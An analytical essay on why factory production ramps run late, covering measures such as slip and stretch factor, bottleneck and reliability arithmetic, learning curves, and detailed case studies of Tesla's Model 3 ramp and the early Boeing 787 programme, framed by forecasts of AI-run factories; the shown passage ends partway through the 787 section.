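# Late factory ramps, from Tesla's Model 3 to the Boeing 787, and what they imply for AI-run factories

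## What a production ramp is and how its lateness is measured

A production ramp is the period in which a factory goes from its first unit to its planned steady rate of output. Makers of cars, aircraft and satellites usually announce that rate, and a date for reaching it, well before the line is running. Many reach the rate late and some never reach it, which affects the customers and investors who planned around the date. Late ramps also matter for newer forecasts in which factories run by artificial intelligence (AI) double the world's physical output about every year, because growth that fast requires one new factory after another to reach its planned rate quickly.

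The end of a ramp is harder to date than its start. Magnanini, Medini and Epureanu, in *Decision making for fast productivity ramp-up of manufacturing systems*, define the end as the point where a factory stably makes good parts at its target rate. By that standard, a plant is still ramping if it hits its target for only one shift, or hits it with parts that need rework.

### From the first unit to the steady rate

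Crews install the machines. Engineers then debug each station until it works reliably on its own, and join the stations into a line, where new faults appear. Workers learn tasks that nobody has done at speed before, and suppliers go through smaller ramps of their own. Much of this happens at once. Magnanini and colleagues write that the usual causes of trouble include badly tuned process settings, machine breakdowns, poor supplier performance and software that is hard to connect on the shop floor.

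Companies often have to start volume production before they have sorted all this out. *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) gives the example of chips and disk drives, which may sell for less than a year, so firms begin full-scale production with a process they barely understand. The written process comes from a laboratory with highly trained staff, small batches and very good equipment. The factory has an ordinary workforce and machines that often can't hold the laboratory's tolerances. The first result is a low yield, meaning that only a small share of the output is good enough to sell.

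On a graph of output against time, a ramp tends to look like a stretched S: nearly flat at first, steep in the middle, flat again near the top. (Tesla described its own Model 3 ramp as an S-curve.) Atkinson and Harris (1963), in *Statistical Parameters in Planning Aero-Engine Production*, measured the shape on nine military jet engines that seven British factories built in the early 1950s. They fitted a logistic curve,

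Y = k / (1 + 10^(a + bX)),

where Y is monthly output as a percentage of the peak, X is the number of months since output began, and k is the ceiling that the curve approaches. Their average values are k = 104, a = 1.40 and b = −0.155. (They print 1.55 for the last figure, but their own values for single engines run from 0.091 to 0.212, so the decimal point has slipped.) With these numbers a factory runs at 11% of its peak in month 3, 26% in month 6, 52% in month 9 and 77% in month 12, and gets to 100% in month 18. Over the year and a half it makes a little under ten months' worth of full output. The missing eight months or so are what Magnanini and colleagues call the production loss, the area between the target line and the actual curve.

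The fit deserves some caution because Atkinson and Harris smoothed the data with a five-month moving average, and for three of the engines the curve matched only part of the record. They also scaled each engine's output to the peak its factory reached, so the result describes the shape of a ramp but not whether production met what was promised.

### Why long chains start slowly

The slowest step in a production chain, the bottleneck, sets the rate of the whole chain. Gershwin (2016), in *Single-part-type, multiple stage systems*, a set of MIT lecture slides, gives the example of ten equally fast machines in a row with unlimited storage between them. Eight of them work 91% of the time, the fifth works 83% and the last works 77%. The line runs at 77% of full speed, and no improvement to the first nine machines changes that. If engineers bring the last machine up to 91%, output rises only to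 83%, because the fifth machine is now the bottleneck. In a ramp, fixing one bottleneck often exposes the next. The bottleneck can also be hard to find, because the biggest pile of half-finished parts, where managers like to look, may be in front of a different machine. In this example, the pile in front of the fifth machine grows faster than the pile in front of the last.

Assuming unlimited storage between stations is optimistic. On a line with no buffers (stocks of parts between stations), one station's failure stops the whole line. If each station works a fraction R of the time and failures are independent, all n stations are working at once a fraction R^n of the time. With fifty stations at 99% each, that is 0.99^50, or about 60% of the time.

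That calculation gives a slightly low result because it assumes a machine can break down while idle. Gershwin presents a formula by the engineer John Buzacott in which only running machines can fail, which gives 66% for the same line. The table applies both methods to fifty stations at several levels of reliability.

| Each station works | Line output, simple multiplication | Line output, Buzacott's formula |
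|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.5% | 15.3% |
| 95% | 7.7% | 27.5% |
| 98% | 36.4% | 49.5% |
| 99% | 60.5% | 66.4% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 95.2% |

Either column helps explain why the S-curve starts flat. A team that halves every station's downtime, from 10% to 5%, has done a great deal of work, but its line is still stopped most of the time. Most of the gain in output comes from later halvings.

Buffers of stock between machines let the rest of a line keep running through a short stoppage, but they take up floor space, and defects in the stock can go unnoticed. Splitting one long line into short parallel ones also reduces the output lost to stoppages. Under the formula used in *Designing Productive Manufacturing Systems without Buffers*, by Freiheit, Shpitalni and colleagues, a single row of 24 machines that each work 95% of the time delivers 29% of its theoretical output, while the same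 machines in eight rows of three deliver 86%. However, each machine in the shorter rows must be flexible enough to do the work of several.

The same multiplication applies to suppliers' chances of delivering on time. If ten suppliers are each on time 90% of the time, all ten are on time 0.9^10, or 35%, of the time. To have the full set of parts nine times out of ten, the factory needs each supplier to be on time about 99% of the time. This again assumes that delays are independent. Suppliers who share a port or a raw material tend to be late together, so if each were still on time 90% of the time, the factory would get its full set more often than 35% of the time, but more parts would be missing in its bad weeks.

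### One factory, several dates

On the first day of year one, the owner of a hypothetical electric van factory forecasts that it will be making 1,000 vans a week twelve months later. That figure is the factory's *stated capacity* (also called nameplate capacity), the output rate a company says a factory is built to reach.

In month 12, on an unusually good day, the line builds 143 vans. Seven such days would make 1,001, so the owner announces that the factory has reached its rate of 1,000 a week. That day's output is a *burst rate*, the output of a line's best day or week, which it may not be able to repeat. The line first builds 1,000 vans in a single week in month 15. Its *sustained rate*, the average output over a quarter or longer with stoppages included, does not reach 1,000 a week until the quarter that ends with month 24.

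Even a mature plant normally has some gap between its burst and sustained rates. Suppose a machine makes 60 parts an hour, runs for nine hours between failures and takes three hours to repair. In Gershwin's terms, its short-term capacity is 60 parts an hour and its long-term capacity is 45. On a new line, failures are frequent and repairs are slow, so the gap is widest in the early months, when a company most wants good news to report.

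Two numbers measure lateness. The *slip* is the time between the promised date for a production rate and the date the factory reached it. The *stretch factor* is the time the ramp took divided by the time forecast, both counted from the day of the forecast. The van factory took 24 months to reach its sustained rate instead of the forecast 12, so its slip is twelve months and its stretch factor is 24/12, or 2.0.

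Measured lateness also depends on when a van is counted. It can be counted when workers have assembled it, when a customer has accepted it, or when the customer can use it as intended. Suppose customers send back so many vans for repairs that accepted vans don't average 1,000 a week until the quarter ending with month 27. Suppose also that many accepted vans sit in depots waiting for a software update, so usable vans don't reach that rate until month 30.

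| What is counted | First reaches 1,000 a week | Slip | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best day, times seven | Month 12 | None | 1.0 |
| Best week | Month 15 | 3 months | 1.25 |
| Quarterly average, assembled | Month 24 | 12 months | 2.0 |
| Quarterly average, accepted | Month 27 | 15 months | 2.25 |
| Quarterly average, usable | Month 30 | 18 months | 2.5 |

All five rows describe the same ramp. An owner could truthfully say that it was on time, and a customer that it took two and a half times as long as planned.

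Both measures also depend on when the forecast was made. If the owner had issued a new forecast in month 10, promising the rate for month 14, then reaching the sustained rate in month 24 would be ten months late instead of twelve, but the stretch factor would be 14/4, or 3.5. Until a factory reaches its rate, both numbers are only minimums and keep growing.

Accurate production rates for the same ramp can differ widely depending on the period they cover. *The LHCb VELO Upgrade Module Construction* (2024) describes a small and very careful ramp that built sensor modules for a particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Its production graph counts only modules good enough for the detector. After about six months of learning, the teams made about 1.5 modules a week, or one every 4.7 days. Then a new batch of circuit boards arrived late and the rate fell. Over the full 493 days,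 the teams averaged one module every 9.5 days, about half the rate they had reached before the delay.

You also can't tell from a production rate how long a single unit takes to get through the factory. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) warns against confusing throughput, cycle time and the time to a first customer sample. It cites a 2021 industry figure of roughly 12 weeks to process an average silicon wafer and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. A chip plant could start wafers at its full planned rate today and ship nothing for three months. Engineers who change an early step may wait nearly as long to see the effect on finished chips.

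### The learning curve

Labour per unit falls as a factory repeats the job. The aircraft engineer T. P. Wright published the regularity in 1936, and it goes by the name of the learning curve or Wright's law:

Y = A·X^b.

Here Y is the labour (or cost) that unit number X takes, A is the labour (or cost) for the first unit, and b is a negative constant. Each doubling of X multiplies Y by 2^b. For jet engine assembly, Atkinson and Harris found a b of about −0.25. Since 2^−0.25 is 0.84, every doubling of cumulative output cut the hours per engine by about 16%. If the first engine takes 1,000 hours, the second takes 841, the 16th takes 500 and the 256th takes 250.

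Slopes differ a good deal between products. *The International Linear Collider Technical Design Report* (2013), which priced the parts of a giant particle accelerator, forecast falls of only 5 to 15% per doubling. The B-17 bomber of the Second World War is at the steep end. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, reports that Boeing's Seattle plant put 142,837 hours of direct labour into each of its first five production airframes in September 1941 and 15,316 hours into each one by August 1944. The standard regression gives a fall of 27.9% per doubling.

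Mishina does not trust that regression. Monthly output and cumulative output rose together during the war, so it is hard to separate Boeing's gains from learning from its gains from scale statistically. A larger sample suggests that scale has a separate effect. Ahern, Ritschel and colleagues (2025), in *Should a Production Rate Variable Be Included in Military Aircraft Learning Curves?*, tested 68 US Air Force programmes and found that adding the production rate to the formula cut the typical error by about 10% on average. The extra term generally helped only after the early ramp.

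The learning curve is of limited use for estimating a ramp's dates, mainly because it leaves out calendar time. It relates the labor hours needed per unit to the number of units already built, so a factory that waits three months for a missing part makes no progress along it. A late ramp therefore also delays the reduction in labor hours that would have made the next units easier to build.

### Making units or running experiments

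Learning comes from experiments as well as repetition. Engineers stop the line, change a setting, run test parts and measure them, and during that time the line makes nothing to sell. Christian Terwiesch and Roger Bohn (2001) model this tradeoff in *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*. In their model, experiments use capacity now and raise output later, and the manager has to divide the line's time between experiments and production each period.

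Experiments that improve a production line are worth more when done early, because there is more time to benefit from them. In an invented example, a line makes 100 units a week and the product will sell for 50 weeks. The manager gives a fifth of the line's time to experiments for the first five weeks, losing 100 units, and the experiments raise output by 5% from then on. Over the remaining 45 weeks the line makes 225 extra units, more than double the loss. If the manager ran the same experiments in weeks 36 to 40, the line would still lose 100 units but gain only 50 over the ten weeks left. Yet the early weeks are also when the product sells at its highest price and customers are waiting, so each unit lost then costs the most. A manager with a public target has one more reason to keep the line running and put the experiments off.

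*Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* adds a second trade-off, between speed and quality. A faster line produces more defects, so pushing for volume can lower the number of good units. Bohn and Terwiesch, in *The Economics of Yield-Driven Processes*, argue that yield matters most when capacity is short, as it is in a ramp. A plant already at full capacity loses a sale when it scraps a unit, whereas one with idle machines can replace the unit for the cost of materials and labour.

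Another drawback of experiments is that successful ones change the process. Terwiesch and Xu model a factory whose knowledge grows with its effort to learn and shrinks with every change to the process, because some of what the staff knew no longer applies. They use the model to explain "copy exactly", a policy that the chipmaker Intel adopted around 1991. Intel equips each new factory with the same machines as the development plant and allows no modifications until yields are high. In the model, freezing the process this way is worthwhile when the firm understands the process poorly at the start, learning is difficult, demand grows steeply and the product's life is short.

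The paper's evidence from practice is weaker. Yields for one Intel chip generation dropped when it moved to volume production, while yields for a later generation, made under the new policy, kept rising. The two generations differed in more than the policy, and Intel's foundation helped pay for the research. A marketing director at an equipment vendor complained that the policy left Intel with some of the oldest machines in the business, and most of Intel's competitors preferred to keep changing the process during the ramp.

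## Tesla Model 3, 2017 to 2019

For the Model 3, its first mass-market car, Tesla designed a process with far more automation than almost any other car plant had, started production before that process worked, and rebuilt parts of it with some 455,000 reservations to fill. This was nearly the opposite of copying a proven process exactly. Its Nevada factory, Gigafactory 1, made the battery packs and drive units. Its plant in Fremont, California, stamped, welded and painted the bodies and assembled the cars. Tesla published targets and output every quarter, so outsiders can follow this ramp more closely than most.

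### Targets and output by quarter

Tesla delivered the first Model 3s to customers on July 28, 2017. In the company's August 2 shareholder letter, chief executive Elon Musk and finance chief Deepak Ahuja wrote that they were confident of building just over 1,500 Model 3s in the third quarter and of reaching 5,000 a week by the end of the year. They also planned to reach 10,000 a week at some point in 2018.

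The first of those forecasts came when a third of the quarter was already over, so it looked only two months ahead. Tesla built 260 cars, which made the forecast nearly six times too high. In its October release, *Tesla Q3 2017 Vehicle Deliveries and Production* (reposted by the forum user Cool James & Black Teacher), the company said that the vast majority of its manufacturing subsystems could run at a high rate but "a handful" had taken longer than expected to activate. Musk called the car "deep in production hell" (Fortune, 2017).

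In its letter of November 1, 2017, Tesla moved its target date for building 5,000 Model 3s a week to late March 2018. In January it moved the date again, to the end of June, after building 2,425 in the fourth quarter. That was nine times the previous quarter's output, but Axios' *Tesla reports jump in electric Model 3 production* (2018) described Wall Street as unimpressed. Fortune's *Why Tesla Model 3 Deliveries Missed the Mark* (2018) reports that Tesla now expected to build about 2,500 a week by the end of March and wanted a more gradual ramp for quality and efficiency. Tesla missed that target too. Its best week up to the middle of April produced 2,270 cars, according to its letter of May 2, 2018.

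Tesla built 5,031 Model 3s in the last seven days of June 2018, according to its production release of July 2. The table compares each quarter's output with the target Tesla had given for it. The weekly averages cover all the days in the quarter, and the figures from late 2018 onwards come from Tesla's *Q4 and FY2019 Update* (2020).

| Quarter | Model 3s built | Average per week | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
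| Q3 2017 | 260 | 20 | Just over 1,500 cars |
| Q4 2017 | 2,425 | 185 | 5,000 a week by the end of December |
| Q1 2018 | 9,766 | 760 | 5,000 a week by late March, later cut to 2,500 |
| Q2 2018 | 28,578 | 2,200 | 5,000 a week by the end of June |
| Q3 2018 | 53,239 | 4,050 | 50,000 to 55,000 cars, and 6,000 a week by late August |
| Q4 2018 | 61,394 | 4,670 | More than in Q3 |
| Q1 2019 | 62,975 | 4,900 | More than in Q4 |
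| Q2 2019 | 72,531 | 5,580 | None for the quarter |
| Q3 2019 | 79,837 | 6,070 | None for the quarter |
| Q4 2019 | 86,958 | 6,620 | 7,000 a week, sustained, at Fremont by the end of December |

If Tesla had built 5,000 Model 3s a week from the start of 2018, it would have made about 129,000 by the end of June. It made 38,344, so the production loss for that half-year alone was around 91,000 cars, or 70% of the planned output.

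### The battery module line

For the first several months, the main bottleneck was the Nevada line that packed battery cells into modules. Each Model 3 battery pack holds four modules, so building 5,000 cars a week requires 20,000 modules, or one every 30 seconds if the line never stops.

The first two of the line's four zones gave Tesla the most trouble. Outside suppliers of manufacturing systems had built key elements of both. Tesla took the two zones over, redesigned much of them, and moved its best engineers to tuning the automated steps and reprogramming the robots. In the November letter, Musk and Ahuja blamed the trouble on the combination of a complex module and an automated process for making it. They also predicted that throughput would rise substantially within weeks, and that the line would eventually run much faster than originally specified.

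Other parts of the chain were well ahead of the modules. By the start of November, the drive unit, seat, paint and stamping lines had each run in short bursts at more than 1,000 sets a week. Pack assembly, body welding and final assembly had reached about 500. But the company had finished an average of only 20 cars a week in the previous quarter, so the speed of the paint and stamping lines could have given a misleading impression of the ramp.

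Tesla stopped waiting for the automated line and set up several semi-automated module lines, on which people did part of the work, while it kept improving the original. With several lines in parallel, a breakdown on one also stopped less of the output. By May 2018 Tesla had largely overcome the bottleneck and expected to make modules for 5,000 cars a week even before it installed a new automated line that its engineers in Germany had designed and built. It still wanted the German line because it expected it to lower costs significantly.

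So Tesla used the extra workers to raise output sooner, at a higher cost per module. In the May letter, Musk and Ahuja warned shareholders that Model 3 profit margins would be slightly lower in the medium term, partly because Tesla had added labour where it had cut back automation.

### General assembly and its robotic lifters

Once modules were arriving in quantity, the next weak point was general assembly in Fremont, where a painted metal body receives its battery, seats, wiring, wheels and all other parts. Tesla's main general assembly line, GA3, depended on an automated parts-delivery system. In Tesla's letter of August 1, 2018, Musk and Ahuja explained that hundreds of robotic lifters were meant to bring components to the line, but the lifters were out of action relatively often and the line was very dense. Together, these problems made GA3 "substantially more complicated" to ramp than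 they had expected.

Tesla did not publish how often the lifters failed, but hundreds of them could greatly reduce a line's output even if each one worked almost all the time. Suppose a line depends on 200 lifters, each of which works 99.5% of the time, and stops whenever one fails. Buzacott's formula gives an output of 50% of full speed. For the line to reach 90%, each lifter would have to work more than 99.9% of the time. A real line does somewhat better, because a few parts usually wait beside each station and a worker can sometimes fetch the next one by hand. But a dense layout probably leaves less room for waiting parts and a repair crew.

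A year earlier, Tesla had presented the density of its production lines as a strength. In the August 2017 letter, Musk and Ahuja wrote that the compact welding and assembly lines would let Fremont build over 500,000 Model 3s a year.

GA3's troubles probably stayed partly hidden while modules were scarce. An assembly line that receives parts for a few hundred cars a week has time to recover from a stuck lifter, but the same fault matters much more at 4,000 a week. Tesla wrote that it only became clear in the second quarter of 2018, close to a year into the ramp, that GA3 would hold production back.

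Tesla responded by replacing automation with manual or semi-automated work in part of the parts-delivery system and at two steps of general assembly. In mid-April it also deliberately stopped production to fix several small, known constraints, and it planned about ten days of such stoppages in total for the second quarter. At the rate of the week before the April stop, ten days of lost production came to roughly 3,200 cars, less than one week of output at the rate Tesla was trying to reach. These measures were large-scale versions of the early experiments in the Terwiesch and Bohn model, and Tesla took them with a public deadline ten weeks away.

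The third remedy was a second assembly line, GA4, with a layout and processes like those of Tesla's older Model S and Model X line. Tesla built it within about three months and credited the speed to the simple design of the Model 3, whose general assembly takes fewer than 50 steps, about 70% fewer than on a conventional line.

GA4, the simpler line, made roughly 20% of the Model 3s in the last week of June, or about 1,000 cars. GA3 made the other 4,000. Without GA4, Tesla would have missed its June target by about a fifth. A month later, Tesla still described GA3 as about to reach 5,000 cars a week.

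By Tesla's account, quality and production cost on GA4 were roughly equal to those on the automated line, GA3. General assembly, excluding components, made up only about 3% of the cost of a Model 3, so automating it could have saved at most that much, and in 2018 it was saving less. Tesla put a good deal of its schedule at risk to reduce this small part of the car's cost, though it may have expected larger gains in later years or cared more about fitting a high output into a small building.

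### "Too much automation too quickly"

Musk and Ahuja admitted in the May 2018 letter that Tesla had made a mistake by adding "too much automation too quickly". They also defended automation at length in the same letter, though people often cite the phrase as a verdict on the whole factory. They wrote that automation had been very successful in the vast majority of Model 3 production, including body welding, general assembly, and the making of inverters and drive units. They called the Model 3 the highest-quality vehicle Tesla had built by every measure, and gave automation much of the credit. Robots had taken over several jobs that were hard on workers' bodies, such as joining the battery pack to the car and fitting the seats and wheels. They described the manual steps as temporary, until full automation could take over again.

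This account may not be fair, because Tesla had an obvious interest in the claim and published no reliability figures for individual lines. The list of successes also included general assembly, which Tesla was describing as its main constraint three months later. Carmakers have stamped, welded and painted with machines for decades, so success there is less impressive than success on a new kind of line would be.

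On the other hand, the pattern of output fits Tesla's claim reasonably well. The drive unit line was among the first to pass 1,000 a week. When Tesla reached 5,000 a week in June 2018, stamping, welding, painting, powertrain and pack assembly were all still highly automated. Tesla retreated from automation only in portions of the module line, part of the parts-delivery system and two assembly steps.

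The ramp could be very late even if most of the automation worked. If nine of ten automated stages can handle 5,000 cars a week and the tenth can handle only 500, the factory makes 10% of its planned output. In the same letter in which they forecast 5,000 a week by December, Musk and Ahuja wrote that production would move only as fast as the "least successful part" of the supply chain and process. It was hard to know in advance which part that would be and how long it would take to fix.

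The product seems to have caused little of the delay. Early Model 3s came in fewer than 100 configurations, against more than 1,500 for the Model S, and Tesla put off the all-wheel-drive and standard-battery versions until it was making 5,000 cars a week. This helped the factory but made customers who wanted those versions wait. Tesla had expected to start selling the basic $35,000 car in the United States in November 2017, but in the third quarter of 2018 the cheapest Model 3 still cost $49,000.

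### One week and a whole quarter

Tesla aimed to build 5,000 Model 3s a week but did not specify for how long it would sustain that rate. It met that target at the end of June 2018. It had a strong reason to do so by then, because in May it had told shareholders that its forecast of profits later that year depended primarily on reaching 5,000 a week.

Tesla averaged about 2,200 Model 3s a week over the second quarter of 2018, so the last seven days ran at more than twice the average and produced almost 18% of the quarter's cars. Something similar had happened six months before. According to a release carried by Electric Cars Report (2018), Tesla built 793 Model 3s in the last seven working days of 2017, and its output in the final few days extrapolated to over 1,000 a week on each manufacturing line. In the following quarter Tesla averaged only 760 a week.

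Tesla built 28,578 Model 3s in the second quarter of 2018 but delivered only 18,440, and at the end of June 11,166 were still on their way to customers. Labour hours per Model 3 fell by about 65% in the second half of the year, so a car from the record week probably needed nearly three times the labour of one built in December.

Tesla repeated its June rate of about 5,000 cars a week several times in July. In its letter of October 24, 2018, Tesla reported a third-quarter average of roughly 4,300 a week, excluding planned shutdowns. With the shutdowns included, the average was about 4,050. In the August letter that reported reaching the 5,000 rate, Tesla had forecast 50,000 to 55,000 cars for the quarter, or 3,800 to 4,200 a week. Management evidently did not expect to sustain 5,000 a week for the whole quarter, and its volume forecast was accurate. Its forecast of a new peak of 6,000 a week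 by late August was too high. Tesla made 5,300 in the last week of September.

Average production then rose slowly, to 4,670 cars a week in the fourth quarter of 2018 and 4,900 in the first quarter of 2019. New versions of the car, fewer working days and a supplier's limit held back growth in that first quarter, according to Tesla's letter of April 24, 2019. In the second quarter of 2019, Tesla built 72,531 Model 3s, or 5,580 a week, according to its letter of July 24, 2019. That was the first full quarter in which production averaged more than 5,000 a week, and also the first in which deliveries did.

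The slip for the 5,000 target is therefore six months if one week at that rate is enough, and eighteen months if a quarter has to average it. The stretch factor also depends on which forecast is used. Tesla had announced the target long before August 2017, in a quarterly report of May 3, 2016, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary of a shareholders' lawsuit over the ramp. The table gives both measures for each of Tesla's forecasts, with a quarterly average counted as reached on the last day of the quarter.

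| Forecast made | Date promised for 5,000 a week | Slip, best week | Stretch factor, best week | Slip, quarterly average | Stretch factor, quarterly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | End of 2017 | 6 months | 1.3 | 18 months | 1.9 |
| August 2017 | End of 2017 | 6 months | 2.2 | 18 months | 4.6 |
| November 2017 | Late March 2018 | 3 months | 1.6 | 15 months | 4.0 |
| January 2018 | End of June 2018 | None | 1.0 | 12 months | 3.1 |

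The August 2017 forecast was the worst, though it should have been easier to get right than the 2016 forecast because Tesla had by then installed its lines and begun production. The slip is the same for both, but in August 2017 only five months remained before the promised date, so the stretch factor is much larger.

Tesla looks better on a third measure, its output over the following year. A chart in the company's update for 2019 marked the end of June 2018 as the point when it reached 5,000 cars a week, which it equated with 250,000 a year. Over the next twelve months it built 250,139 Model 3s. That is an average of about 4,800 a week rather than 5,000, because the annual figure assumes 50 working weeks at full speed. Production averaged less than 5,000 a week in three of the four quarters and more in the other. The burst week was therefore a good guide to the next year's output, though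 not to that of the quarter in which it happened.

### What became of 10,000 a week

Tesla never made 10,000 Model 3s a week in 2018 or 2019. It kept the 10,000 figure in its shareholder letters for two years but changed what the figure referred to.

| Date of letter | What the 10,000 a week covered | When |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Model 3s | At some point in 2018 |
| November 2017 | Model 3s | No date; Tesla would add the capacity after reaching 5,000 |
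| August 2018 | Model 3s | Some time in 2019 |
| January 2019 | Model 3s from two factories: 7,000 from Fremont and 3,000 from a new plant in Shanghai | Fremont's 7,000 by the end of 2019; no firm date for the total |
| July 2019 | All Tesla models together | By the end of 2019 |

In November 2017 Musk and Ahuja wrote that they had always intended to add capacity for 10,000 cars a week only after Tesla was running at 5,000. They repeated this in Tesla's letter of February 7, 2018, and sensibly explained that they could use what they had learned and spend less on equipment. But the August letter had set a date of 2018 for the higher rate without making it depend on reaching the lower one. If the second expansion has to wait for the first, any delay in the first also delays the second.

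Tesla was also late in reaching the last version of the target. In the fourth quarter of 2019 it built 104,891 vehicles of all models, or about 8,000 a week. In the third quarter of 2020 it built 145,036, or about 11,000 a week, according to its production release of October 2, 2020. Of these, 128,044 were Model 3s or Model Ys, an average of about 9,700 a week from two factories. The Model Y is a sport utility vehicle that shares many of its parts with the Model 3. That quarter ended nearly two years after the end of 2018, the latest date that the original forecast allowed.

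Some of the gap may reflect choice as well as difficulty. Tesla cut its planned capital spending for 2018 from more than $3.4 billion to under $2.5 billion, and chose to get more out of its existing lines instead of duplicating them. It also became profitable sooner than the targets implied, earning $312 million in the third quarter of 2018 while making well under 5,000 Model 3s a week, and after that it had less need to hurry. But in Tesla's letter for the fourth quarter of 2018 (2019), Musk and Ahuja planned to run Model 3 production at its maximum rate throughout 2019, and the company did not present that year's lower output as a decision to build fewer cars.

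That letter also contains the shortest burst in the series. Tesla reported that every part of the Model 3 process had run for 24 hours at a rate that extrapolated to 7,000 cars a week, though the parts may not all have done so at the same time. Tesla expected to sustain 7,000 a week at Fremont by the end of 2019. In the last quarter of that year it averaged about 6,600, including a small number of cars from Shanghai, which was close by the standards of the earlier forecasts.

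### The shareholders' lawsuit

Shareholders who had relied on the 5,000 target when buying Tesla stock sued the company in October 2017. In *Wochos v. Tesla*, they alleged that Musk knew the target was out of reach when he repeated it. According to their complaint, former employees had told him as early as 2016 that the plant had no chance of making 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of 2017.

No court decided whether the allegation about the warnings was true. A federal district court in California dismissed the case in August 2018, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld a dismissal in January 2021. At that stage, judges assume the facts alleged in the complaint are true and ask whether they would break the law. The allegation is therefore weak evidence of what Musk's staff believed, though the ruling is a good guide to what a production target means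 legally.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements, which include plans and objectives for future operations. A statement is protected if it comes with meaningful warnings about what might go wrong, or if the shareholders fail to prove that the speaker knew it was false. Tesla's letters listed many risks, and the August 2017 letter mentioned delays in manufacturing and suppliers' ability to deliver Model 3 parts in growing volumes. Because meaningful warnings are enough regardless of what the speaker believed, the claim over the target did not depend on whether Musk had heard that it was impossible. In a passage that A&O Shearman quotes, the district court said that the securities laws "do not punish companies for failing to achieve targets".

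Tesla headed its August 2017 letter with the statement that Model 3 production was "on track" to meet its targets. The shareholders argued that this phrase described the present state of the factory and so was not a forecast covered by the safe harbor. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. It reasoned that anyone who announces a goal implies that it is achievable under present conditions, so calling the goal "on track" only repeats the announcement. If such phrases counted as statements of fact, the safe harbor would protect almost nothing. It would not have covered a concrete false claim about the present or the past, such as an invented count of cars already built.

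A decent argument for this rule is that if companies could be sued for every missed target, they would publish fewer targets, or only very cautious ones, and investors would know less. But under the rule, investors have little legal assurance that a published target reflects what the company's own engineers expect.

The numbers in Tesla's letters are therefore not equally reliable. The figure of 260 cars for the third quarter of 2017 is a count, and Tesla could have faced liability for falsifying it. The figure of 5,031 cars for the last week of June 2018 is also a count, but it covers only one week. Tesla extrapolated the early 2019 rate of 7,000 cars a week from single days. The rate of 10,000 a week was a goal, as was 5,000 a week until Tesla reached it.

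Stated capacity describes equipment that exists, so it falls somewhere between a count of cars built and a production goal. In its update for 2019, Tesla listed an installed capacity of 400,000 cars a year at Fremont for the Model 3 and Model Y combined. At the pace of the last quarter of 2019, it was building about 348,000 Model 3s a year, or 87% of that figure, and it had not yet started building the Model Y. Installed capacity was therefore a fairly good guide to output two and a half years after the first car. In the last quarter of 2017, by contrast, Tesla had many of the same machines in place and had shown that several of its lines could run at 1,000 a week, but it finished only about 26 cars a day on average.

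## Boeing 787, 2004 to 2026

The Boeing 787 Dreamliner is a long-haul airliner with a fuselage and wings made mostly of carbon-fibre composite instead of the aluminium used in older airliners. Tesla could tear out a bad line and build another because most of its bottlenecks were in its own buildings. Boeing, however, had outsourced about 70% of the 787's development and production, and its ramp often stalled in factories it did not run. The first aircraft reached its customer more than three years late. Output then rose roughly as planned for eight years, but Boeing lost most of it in 2020 and 2021. By late 2026, production had recovered to a little over half its peak rate.

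### From launch to first delivery

Boeing launched the 787 programme in April 2004 with an order for 50 aircraft from All Nippon Airways (ANA). It planned a first flight in August 2007 and a first delivery in May 2008. Slip and stretch factor, which measure how late a production rate is reached, also apply to these two dates.

| Milestone | Planned | Actual | Slip | Stretch factor from April 2004 |
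|---|---|---|---|---|
| First flight | August 2007 | December 2009 | 28 months | 1.7 |
| First delivery | May 2008 | September 2011 | 40 months | 1.8 |

Zhao (2016), in *Risk Sharing in Joint Product Development*, measures the 787's development from January 2003, when Boeing began to design and sell the aircraft. By that count, Boeing planned 64 months and took 104, a stretch factor of 1.6. Zhao compares this with the A380, for which Airbus planned 62 months and took 82, and with the 777, Boeing's previous all-new airliner. Boeing had also planned 64 months for the 777 and delivered it on time in May 1995. The company therefore had some reason to trust its schedules, but it planned to build the 787 differently from the 777.

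### Fifty partners and a three-day assembly

Sodhi and Tang (2012) explain the reasoning in *Application*, a chapter on the 787 to which Joshua Zimmerman contributed. Boeing wanted to cut development time from the usual six years to four, and development costs from $10 billion to $6 billion. For the older 737, thousands of suppliers sent parts to Boeing, whose workers took 30 days to assemble an aircraft. For the 787, Boeing dealt directly with only about 50 "tier-1" partners. Each partner would design a large piece of the aircraft, manage the smaller suppliers below it and ship the piece complete. Boeing's workers in Everett, Washington, would then join the pieces in three days.

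Mitsubishi made the wing boxes, and Fuji made the centre wing box between them. Kawasaki and the American company Spirit made the front of the fuselage, Italy's Alenia made most of the middle, and Vought, also American, made the rear. These partners paid for their own development work and agreed to a fixed price per aircraft, which Boeing would start paying only after the first one was certified and delivered. In return, they kept the rights to their designs.

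The arrangement let partners develop their sections at the same time, and Boeing had to raise much less money at the start. Zhao adds that giving work to a country helps to sell aircraft there. By November 2008 Boeing had orders for 895 Dreamliners.

A three-day assembly works only if every section arrives finished. An assembly hall's output equals the number of aircraft it can hold divided by the time each one stays. A hall with room for one aircraft produces ten a month if each stays three days, and one a month if each stays thirty. Boeing's hall held several aircraft, but the same proportion applies. If finishing incomplete sections makes assembly take ten times as long, output falls by 90% unless the company finds ten times the space.

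### Unfinished sections and missing fasteners

The sections of the first aircraft had reached Everett by May 2007. Zhao reports that the structure of Vought's rear fuselage was 16% complete, with no systems installed, and that the nose and forward fuselage had sagged out of shape on the journey because frames and floor beams were missing. Boeing had to redesign joints between sections from different partners, and it had to use temporary fasteners because the permanent ones had not arrived. Boeing still presented the aircraft to the public in July 2007, and from the outside it looked complete.

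The metals company Alcoa had quoted a lead time of 60 weeks for the permanent fasteners. Boeing pooled its partners' orders and negotiated for a better price, which Zhao says prolonged the wait. Zhao argues that no fastener takes 60 weeks to make and that Alcoa was bargaining. Alcoa may have been bargaining, but a long lead time can also reflect a queue. A plant that makes 1,000 fasteners a week and already has orders for 59,000 will deliver the next 1,000 ordered in week 60, even if each takes an hour to make.

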